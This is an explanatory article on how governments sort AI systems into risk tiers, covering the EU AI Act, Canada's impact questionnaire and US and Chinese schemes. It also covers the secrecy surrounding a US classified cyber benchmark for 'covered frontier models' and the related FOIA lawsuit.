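# How governments rank AI systems by risk, and why some designations are secret

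## What does it mean when a government classifies an AI system?

A government can classify an artificial intelligence (AI) system in two senses. It can sort the system into a category, usually by how much harm the system might do, and attach duties or restrictions to that category. Or it can mark information about the system secret. A government can do either without the other. For example, a city council can rank its parking chatbot as low risk without keeping anything secret, and an intelligence agency can keep a test result secret without ranking the model that produced it. To avoid confusion, it is easier to call the first "sorting" or "ranking" and to use "classified" only for secrets.

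Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describe classifying an AI system as choosing a few of its observable characteristics, such as its autonomy or its impact, and giving the system one predefined label for each. With the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security, they developed four such frameworks, then had more than 360 people use them to sort systems over 1,800 times. The better frameworks produced more than twice the share of consistent and accurate answers that the worst one did. People judged a system's impact well but its autonomy badly, though they did better on autonomy when the levels had descriptive names ("action", "decision", "perception") instead of high, medium and low. Their answers also varied more when the description of a system left out a specific use. A system's risk tier, the level of concern a rule assigns to it, therefore depends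 a good deal on how officials word the scale and what they know about the system.

Secrecy markings, by contrast, rank information by the damage its disclosure would do. The UK Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) sets out three levels. OFFICIAL covers most government information, whose compromise would cause moderate damage at worst. SECRET is for information whose compromise could threaten life or seriously damage national security, and TOP SECRET is for the most sensitive material. The United States also has three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret). Neither scale measures how dangerous an AI system is. The file on a fairly weak model may be top secret because it reveals how an agency hunts for software flaws, while the same agency may publish a long report on a model that worries it more.

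One American programme combines the two senses by sorting AI models according to their capabilities and keeping the measurement process secret. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump ordered agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process", in which evaluators score models on a fixed set of tasks, to measure the models' cyber capabilities. He also ordered them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

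### Five things to publish or withhold

An agency can publish some parts of a scheme like this and keep others secret, so each part's secrecy is a separate question. The criteria are the stated grounds for putting a system in a category, such as its use by employers to screen applicants. The test is the procedure officials use to find out whether a particular system meets the criteria, and its threshold is the score or other measure above which the system belongs in the category. A designation is the official decision that a named model, developer or supplier belongs to the category. A monitoring list records which models, developers or partners an agency has designated. An assessment reports what a model can do or what risks it carries, and need not lead to a designation.

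| What an agency may publish | A real example | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The high-risk uses set out in the European Union's AI Act | Open |
| Test and threshold | The cyber benchmark for US covered frontier models | Closed (classified) |
| Designation | The US government's labelling of the AI company Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" | Open |
| Monitoring list | The "trusted partners" that may use a US covered frontier model before its wider release | Closed (classified and commercially confidential) |
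| Assessment | The US Commerce Department's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model | Open |

A government can publish a risk threshold while keeping secret how it tests whether a system meets it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export-control rules have for decades set public limits, such as the bit length of encryption or the performance of computing hardware. Companies could work out their obligations from those numbers while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified.

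A designation must be public for other people to react to it. After the federal government labelled Anthropic, California's governor responded in March 2026 by ordering a review of any new federal designations, according to Faegre Drinker's *national policy framework for artificial intelligence and other developments*, a law firm's bulletin. California may keep buying from a company if the state's chief information security officer thinks the federal label is improper.

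NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists among its news a finished assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters. A reader can learn from such an assessment how one model performs without learning which American models, if any, are over the classified threshold.

### Sorting by use, by ability and by origin

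Public bodies sort AI systems by what people use them for, what they can do, or where they come from. This choice largely determines what kind of list officials produce and how easily they can publish it.

Classifying AI systems by use produces a list of purposes, and sometimes a register of individual systems under it. The EU's AI Act mostly works this way. The same language model may face strict rules when an employer uses it to filter job applications and hardly any when a shop uses it to write product descriptions. The register can grow very long, but compiling it doesn't require a secret test, because an official only has to know what each system is for. People also seem to find use easier to judge, since CSET's respondents classified a system's deployment context more reliably than its technical characteristics.

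Sorting by ability produces a short list of models that goes out of date quickly, because any new release may pass the threshold. Models have to be tested, and before release only the developer can provide them. CSET concluded that sorting systems by technical characteristics takes more information than is typically available, which helps to explain why the US programme asks developers for up to 30 days of early access. The pressure for secrecy is also strongest when governments sort by ability, because the tasks in a serious cyber test may show an adversary which attacks the government can recognise.

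Sorting by origin produces a list of companies or countries. A label on a supplier applies to all its products, regardless of capability, and requires no benchmark testing. It has little effect unless buyers know the supplier's name, so these designations tend to become public, although an agency could share one only with its own purchasing staff. The weakness of this method is that the stated reason for a designation may have little to do with the technology. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that a judge found the Trump administration's blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful.

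Actual schemes combine these bases. Trump's order mentions only cyber capabilities as grounds for designation. But Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, citing Politico, reports that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as a review of models whose developers do not release their code. If both accounts are right, a Chinese open-weight model could have the same cyber capabilities as a designated American model without being designated itself.

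### Classified, unreleased and commercially confidential

Governments withhold information on different legal grounds, and one American lawsuit involves most of them. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested records on the covered-model programme under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires US agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1, 2026. On October 30 the government answered that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages, were exempt. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the accompanying Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the ground for withholding it.

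Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret because its release could harm national security. Information that is merely sensitive does not qualify. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, restated the rule that an agency may withhold information under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) only if it meets the substantive criteria of the executive order on classification and officials properly classified it under that order.

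Much government information carries no such marking and is still never released. British officials add "-SENSITIVE" to OFFICIAL information that they do not intend to release and that might interest hostile actors, activists or the media. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". To withhold an unclassified record requested under FOIA, an agency needs an exemption other than the one for classified information. For a seven-page draft executive order from May 2026, the government relied solely on Exemption 5, which protects presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

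The Vaughn index lists 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI labs, that identify the trusted partners. The government says the partners' names derive from confidential customer lists that ONCD, the White House cyber office, received for national security purposes. Commercial confidentiality protects a business, but the government also claimed Exemption 1 and a cybersecurity statute under Exemption 3 for the same records, so the names would stay hidden even if every customer on the lists agreed to be named.

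It can be hard to tell whether a document is classified. In Trump's order, the word "classified" describes the benchmarking process but does not appear in the paragraph on the voluntary framework, which sets the terms on which developers take part. TecnoAndroid, covering the lawsuit, described the framework as unclassified. Yet ONCD cited Exemption 1, which covers classified information, among its grounds for withholding the seven-page text. The text may repeat something from the classified benchmark, or officials may have classified it later, but the index does not show which.

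### Shallow and deep secrets

Secrets also differ in how much outsiders know about what they are missing. *Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), is the standard treatment. It applies to the state a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele had drawn for private dealings. If the public knows that an agency is withholding photographs of detainee abuse but has not seen them, the photographs are a shallow secret. If no outsider has any reason to suspect that the photographs exist, they are a deep secret.

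The difference matters because people can ask for a shallow secret, sue for it or make an informed guess about it. The Unredacted blog post *what is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that it is difficult to request a record without knowing that it exists. US agencies can also deliberately keep a requester from knowing, by refusing to confirm or deny that they hold any records. Pozen accepts that many state secrets are defensible, but finds deep ones much harder to justify.

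Most cases fall between the two extremes, and Pozen proposes to measure a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. The sorts of people can matter even when the number barely changes. In his example, CIA officials plan to assassinate a foreign leader, and a handful of Justice Department lawyers find out. The secret becomes much shallower because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they may well object.

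By these measures the covered-model programme is a shallow secret. The president announced the classified test in a public order before anyone had built it. The Vaughn index then showed that emails about trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17, 2026, concern access to a covered model, which implies that the government had treated at least one model as covered. The limits on who will know the results are more concerning. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) expects participating companies to learn their own models' scores, while the public, many security professionals at infrastructure companies and possibly even developers' own staff without clearance will not.

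Pozen adds that how deep a secret is depends on how narrowly one describes it, which he calls the problem of specification. Everybody can know that the US government designates models, but an outsider may not know whether it has designated a particular unannounced model, or even that the model exists.

### The bodies involved

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, has the central role. Its director decides which models count as covered after consulting other officials. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) handles the framework.

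Most of the published American work comes from a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations", but its work is not fully separate from the government's classified work. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said the agreements also supported testing in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. The centre has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI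 safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. It tests advanced models and publishes research, but it is not a regulator and cannot forbid a release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and has legal powers to do so.

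These governments share no common scale of AI threat levels, so a rank in one system cannot be converted into a rank in another. "High-risk" in the EU usually describes a sensitive use. Canada's impact levels apply to automated decisions by its federal departments, and the British institute reports its findings without placing models in legal tiers. The American category has a single threshold, which the public cannot see. The order itself does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress.

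## How do public bodies sort AI systems into levels of concern?

The European Union, Canada, the United States and China have each published a scheme for ranking AI systems. The EU ranks most systems by their purpose but has a separate rule for the most capable models. Canada adds up points from a questionnaire. The US government has a single category for AI that federal agencies rely on for important decisions. Under Chinese guidance, a system's rank depends on its use, abilities and reach. These criteria are all public, but the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified.

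### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

The AI Act became law in 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 with a second regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives the combined text. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Legislators made most of the risk judgments in advance by listing the uses they considered dangerous, so officials do not estimate probability or severity to decide a system's tier. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a spy agency's tools may have no EU risk tier.

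Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices. An employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a facial-recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, or use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person. Other bans cover harmful manipulation, some kinds of social scoring, and attempts to work out people's race, politics or sexuality from their biometric data. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need approval first from a judge or an independent authority.

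The Digital Omnibus added bans on AI that makes realistic sexual images or recordings of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on December 2, 2026. Unlike most of the Act's tiers, these bans depend partly on what a system can do. A provider (the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market) breaks the law if it sells a system for either purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of the system and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

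High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have duties such as risk management, testing, technical documentation and human oversight. Some systems are high-risk because of Article 6(1), which sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must also require a third-party check of the product. The laws are listed in Annex I and cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

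The 2026 amendments narrowed this route. A component now counts as performing a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that stops lift doors closing on passengers would qualify, but one that predicts which floor the lift should wait at probably would not. The amendments also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. Under the European Union's official text, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

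Other systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use. It covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The high-risk uses listed within each area are specific. They include working out a person's credit score but not detecting financial fraud, and identifying people remotely by their faces but not confirming that a person is who they claim to be. The Commission can add a use if it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The EU would have to change the law to add a ninth area.

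A system on the Annex III list can still escape the tier under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must fit one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human judgement or influencing it without proper review.
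- It does preparatory work for one of the listed uses.

None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Under EU law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like someone's behaviour, health or reliability. A program that predicts which job applicants will do well could not qualify for an exception, though one that puts applications in date order might.

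The provider, which has the most to gain from a lower tier, makes the first judgement about whether an exception applies. It must record its reasoning before it sells the system, and national authorities can ask to see that record. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form for exempted systems but kept the duty to register them.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late. Legislators therefore moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules begin will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the amendment's recitals, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline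 can keep selling identical units afterwards.

### Transparency duties and systemic-risk models

Article 50 of the AI Act sets transparency rules for certain kinds of AI. People should know when they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must also mark the output in a form that software can read. Generators on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply with this marking rule, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the other transparency duties had no such extension.

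These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk rules, although commentators often describe them as a level between high-risk and harmless systems. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants would have to meet both sets of requirements.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, need a different approach because officials can't classify them by a single use. The Act treats such a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

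Engineers often estimate this number by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

The model falls just short. With 20 trillion tokens the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

Counting operations is useful because a developer can do it before the model exists. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. But operations are only a rough guide to ability. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capabilities from less computing, so the Act lets the Commission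 change the threshold. The 2026 amendments left it at 10^25.

The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU automatically counts as having a high impact on the market, but that is only one of the criteria. The provider of a designated model can ask for a new decision after six months if it has new reasons.

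Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

| EU category | What puts a system or model in it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A practice banned by Article 5 | February 2, 2025; December 2, 2026 for the two new bans |
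| High-risk uses | A use in Annex III, unless an exception applies | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk products | A safety role in a product under Annex I | August 2, 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Certain functions, such as generating images | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marking by older generators |
| Systemic-risk models | High-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market |

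The EU's rules for sorting AI by ability are already in force, but most of its better-known rules for sorting AI by use have yet to take effect.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's scheme covers only federal departments. It applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. Before a department builds such a system, it must fill in the questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it.

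The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. The last column of the table gives the points for an invented project.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Invented project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **90** |

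The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consulting people and 67 for measures such as checking data quality, protecting privacy and letting people challenge a decision. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, which means 62 or more, it deducts 15% from its raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.

The final score, as a percentage, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% upwards. If the percentage is a share of the 169-point maximum, the invented project works out as follows:

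- With 61 mitigation points, it gets no deduction. Its score is 90 ÷ 169, or about 53%, which is Level III.
- With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5. That is about 45% of the maximum, which is Level II.

The 62nd mitigation point can therefore lower a project's level, although the first 61 have no effect. No project can drop more than one level this way, and one with a raw score above about 88% of the maximum stays at Level IV whatever its mitigation score.

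The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise claims is consistent with the formula. The system has a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score is far too low for a deduction, so the final score is also 30 and the system is at Level I. At this level, the department does not have to obtain peer review or notify the people affected. Requirements for peer review and human involvement increase with the level.

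The questionnaire makes a department think about its system in some detail, but the department does the scoring itself. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on the mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm. But on the risk questions, a department that knows little about its system may get a lower impact level than one that has studied it closely.

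### The American category and the Chinese grades

The US government ranks its own civilian uses of AI under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum has only one special category, "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include people's civil rights and privacy, their access to jobs, housing, credit or government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

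The memorandum also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An agency can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing why a particular use does not meet the definition. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train and oversee the people who use it, and offer those affected a way to appeal. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems.

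The high-impact category is separate from the designation of covered frontier models and depends on how an agency uses a system. An old, simple statistical model can be high-impact if an agency relies on it to refuse benefits, but even the most powerful model is not if the agency only uses it to edit meeting notes.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 suggests grading the risk of an AI application by where people use it, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. The country's cybersecurity standards committee published the framework with other bodies in September 2025. Its five grades run from low risk to extremely serious risk. The same model could therefore rank higher in a hospital than in a video game, and higher still if it served a hundred million patients. The framework is guidance, not binding law, and its grading principles leave more to judgement than Canada's formula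 does.

### One border tool under three schemes

Suppose a border agency wants a tool that scores every arriving traveller from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to break immigration rules. The tool would base the score on booking records and past trips, and an officer would look at the score before deciding whom to question.

In the EU this tool is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to judge the security, migration or health risk of a person entering a member state. The European Commission explains that people in this position are often vulnerable and depend on what the authorities decide. None of the exceptions apply, because the tool profiles travellers. The officer's involvement does not exempt it either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk,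 since it does not change the system's purpose.

A small change of purpose could greatly change how the Act treats the tool. If the agency used the same data to predict which travellers were smuggling drugs, it would be predicting a crime, and the tool might fall under the Article 5 ban if the prediction were based solely on profiling. If a security service used the tool exclusively for national security, the Act would not apply.

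In Canada the tool is in scope because it supports a decision about a person, but its level depends on the agency's answers to the questionnaire. If it had the same 90 risk points as the invented project, it would be at Level III with weak mitigation and Level II with strong mitigation. A Canadian agency can lower its tool's level by consulting more people and adding safeguards before it completes the final questionnaire. The same steps would improve a European agency's tool but would not change its tier.

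In the United States, whether a tool that scores travellers is high-impact depends on how much officers rely on the score. If a high score usually sends a traveller to questioning, the score is probably a principal basis for the decision, which makes the tool high-impact. Agencies must also presume that tools used to assess individuals' risk in law enforcement are high-impact. But the agency could argue that officers treat the score as one clue among many. If an official accepted that argument, the tool would no longer be classed as high-impact, and the duties to test it and offer appeals would no longer apply.

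If the agency told its officers to rely less on the score, the effect would differ under the three schemes. The EU tier would stay the same. In Canada, a few answers might change, since the questionnaire covers how a system assists or replaces human judgement. In the United States, the change could determine how the system is classified. The American approach makes some sense, because a score that nobody follows does little harm. But outsiders would find it difficult to check how much officers rely on a score, and officers may rely on it more than their instructions suggest.

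Protections for AI systems with the strictest label do not take effect first. The EU's duties for new border tools begin in December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. AI components of the EU's large shared databases, including the travel authorisation system ETIAS, have until the end of 2030 to comply if they enter service before August 2027.

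### How consistently do people apply these schemes?

For its 2021 experiment, CSET recruited people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each of them one of the four frameworks (Aiken, 2021, *Classifying AI Systems*). Participants read short descriptions of real systems, including a missile defence system, a credit scorer and a program that plays the board game Go.

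Three of the frameworks covered only a system's autonomy and impact. The fourth, based on work at the OECD, covered nine characteristics. Aiken counted a rating as consistent if at least 65% of people gave a system the same level, and as accurate if at least 65% chose the same level as the experts.

Even the best results were mediocre. With the most successful short framework, people were both consistent and accurate on 44% of ratings, covering the impact of five of the eight systems but the autonomy of only two. With the longer framework, they were consistent on 51% of ratings and accurate on 48%. Across all the frameworks, the average person agreed with the experts about half the time. A one-page summary of the levels helped, since people who used one of the frameworks without it matched the experts on only 43% of ratings.

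Respondents sometimes agreed with each other but not with the experts. In the longer framework, 76% of them rated the autonomy of a program that predicts drug interactions as medium, while the experts had rated it low. Respondents were also reluctant to call any system non-critical, perhaps because they assumed that anything using AI must be important.

These numbers probably understate how well trained officials could do. The respondents were members of the public who had only about a paragraph on each system, and too few government officials answered the survey for CSET to report their results. The experts also sometimes disagreed with each other, so Aiken puts more weight on consistency than on accuracy.

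But the gap between impact and autonomy matters for the current schemes. To look up a use in Annex III, an official mostly needs to know where a system is used and whom it affects. Several of the hardest legal questions depend on how much of the work a system leaves to a human. Examples are whether a tool does merely "preparatory" work under Article 6(3), and whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision under the American memorandum. If officials have the same difficulty as CSET's respondents, they will agree more often about which uses are on a list than about which systems deserve an exception.

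The EU's experience suggests that professionals struggle too. In the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council of the EU accepted that the original definition of a safety component was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems qualified. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. In its draft, the Commission tries to cover every area but warns that the examples are not exhaustive and may change. Examples are a sensible remedy, but they will help less with systems that resemble none of them.

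### Sorting a system more than once

A rank can also be correct when officials assign it and wrong a year later. In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports the conclusions of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The group recommended sorting advanced AI systems repeatedly, from before training begins until after release.

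Before training, a developer can forecast a model's abilities from the planned computing power, data and design, and put it in a provisional tier. If the forecast is worrying, the developer can protect the model against theft from the first day, rather than waiting for test results, by which time someone may already have stolen it. The developer tests partly finished versions during training to check the forecast, then tests again when the main training ends and after the final stage, in which developers usually add safeguards such as teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests.

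A model may need to be sorted again after release because it can become more dangerous even if the model itself stays the same. A skilled criminal group may start using it, or someone may discover a new way around its safeguards. Users may also get more out of an old model by connecting it to better tools or giving it more time to reason. Testing every old model each time this happens would be expensive, so Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping similar models and testing one from each group. They admit nobody yet knows how well one model's results would predict another's.

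The group also wanted tiers to reflect expected harm, not just ability, wherever experts can estimate that harm. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Since the estimates will be uncertain, a model close to a boundary should go into the higher tier, and the margin should be wider where measurement is poor or the possible harm is greater. Cybersecurity seemed a good place to begin, because experts already record attacks and have a baseline. For other dangers, such as loss of control over an AI system, the estimates may be too uncertain to use, so the group recommended working from detailed scenarios instead.

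These are recommendations from a meeting, and no one has tested whether repeated sorting prevents enough harm to justify the effort. The reasoning is still persuasive for models whose abilities and users change quickly. It also reveals a weakness in the EU's 10^25 presumption, which relies on forecasting a model's abilities from computing power. Methods that let a model reason for longer after training make its final abilities harder to predict.

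Canada comes closest to this advice. Its departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The EU can designate a general-purpose model at any time. But a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules begin can stay outside them as long as its design does not change significantly, even if the people using it or trying to misuse it have changed completely. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline for complying.

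## How does the United States designate a "covered frontier model"?

In Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, President Trump gave officials 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to build the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) share the work. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute.

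### One model's path through the order

Suppose an American company is finishing a closed model called Heron. Its engineers notice that Heron is unusually good at finding software flaws, and they want to know whether it will be a covered frontier model.

The designation depends on the classified benchmark. The text in the Federal Register does not describe the benchmark's tasks or scale. If, for example, scores ran from 0 to 100 and the threshold were 70, a model called Heron would be covered with a score of 74, have the same status with 99, and not be covered with 69. Because there is only one threshold, a small measurement error could decide the status of a model near it, and the order has no rule for borderline cases.

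The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Read literally, the provision covers only where to set the threshold, but the order does not give any other official the job of applying it to a particular model. NIST helps to design the benchmark, but the NSA director does not have to consult it, so its AI testing centre, CAISI, has no guaranteed say in the decision.

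Under the voluntary framework, Heron's developer can ask the government to determine whether the model is covered while it is still in development. Officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so they could tell the company that Heron is covered without saying by how much it qualified.

The company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". If it plans to give Heron to those partners on May 1, officials can have it from April 1. This period ends when the partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage. If that stage lasts six weeks, the public gets Heron in mid-June, about ten weeks after the government did. An earlier draft gave officials 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day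 government access to frontier models*. Trump declined to sign that draft in May.

The company and the government choose the trusted partners together, though the order does not specify who decides if they disagree. The partners are supposed to use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. A designation can therefore bring a model to some users sooner and delay it for everyone else.

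Heron's developer may also refuse to do any of this. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, and states that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. If another department restricted Heron under a different law, the developer could not rely on section 3(c) to sue. The Commerce Department used such a law against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

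### What reporters learned about the framework

The order classifies the benchmark but not the voluntary framework, so policymakers expected to read the framework. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that on August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline and declined to reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, and on August 4 officials went through the finished version with them and other companies, including Meta and Nvidia.

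Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on that meeting who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop*. Their account differs from the order in several ways.

| | Executive order (June) | Framework, as reported (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of cyber capability | Closed-source, state-of-the-art models with national security risks |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
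| When to submit | While "under development" | As close to public release as possible |
| Who is involved | The NSA director decides after consulting others | Various officials review the model, with no single office in charge |
| Security during review | Protections against leaks, theft and insiders, with no details | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

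The reported definition is broader than the order because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which a cyber benchmark would not measure. It is also narrower, because "state-of-the-art" depends on what other models can do. If officials apply that term strictly, a model could lose its covered status when better ones appear, even though its hacking ability hasn't changed. With a fixed threshold, the number of covered models would keep growing.

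It is unclear how the benchmark relates to the definition. The framework's three conditions might only determine which models the NSA tests, in which case the score would still determine the designation. Or officials might weigh the score along with other evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

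According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the participating companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Before the voluntary framework existed, the Commerce Department imposed mandatory limits on two Anthropic models. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the department about Mythos 5, its most powerful model, and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards that it had just released to the public. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone.

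Commerce did this through an "is informed" letter rather than Trump's order. These letters are issued under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department's export-control bureau can use one to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The bureau had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

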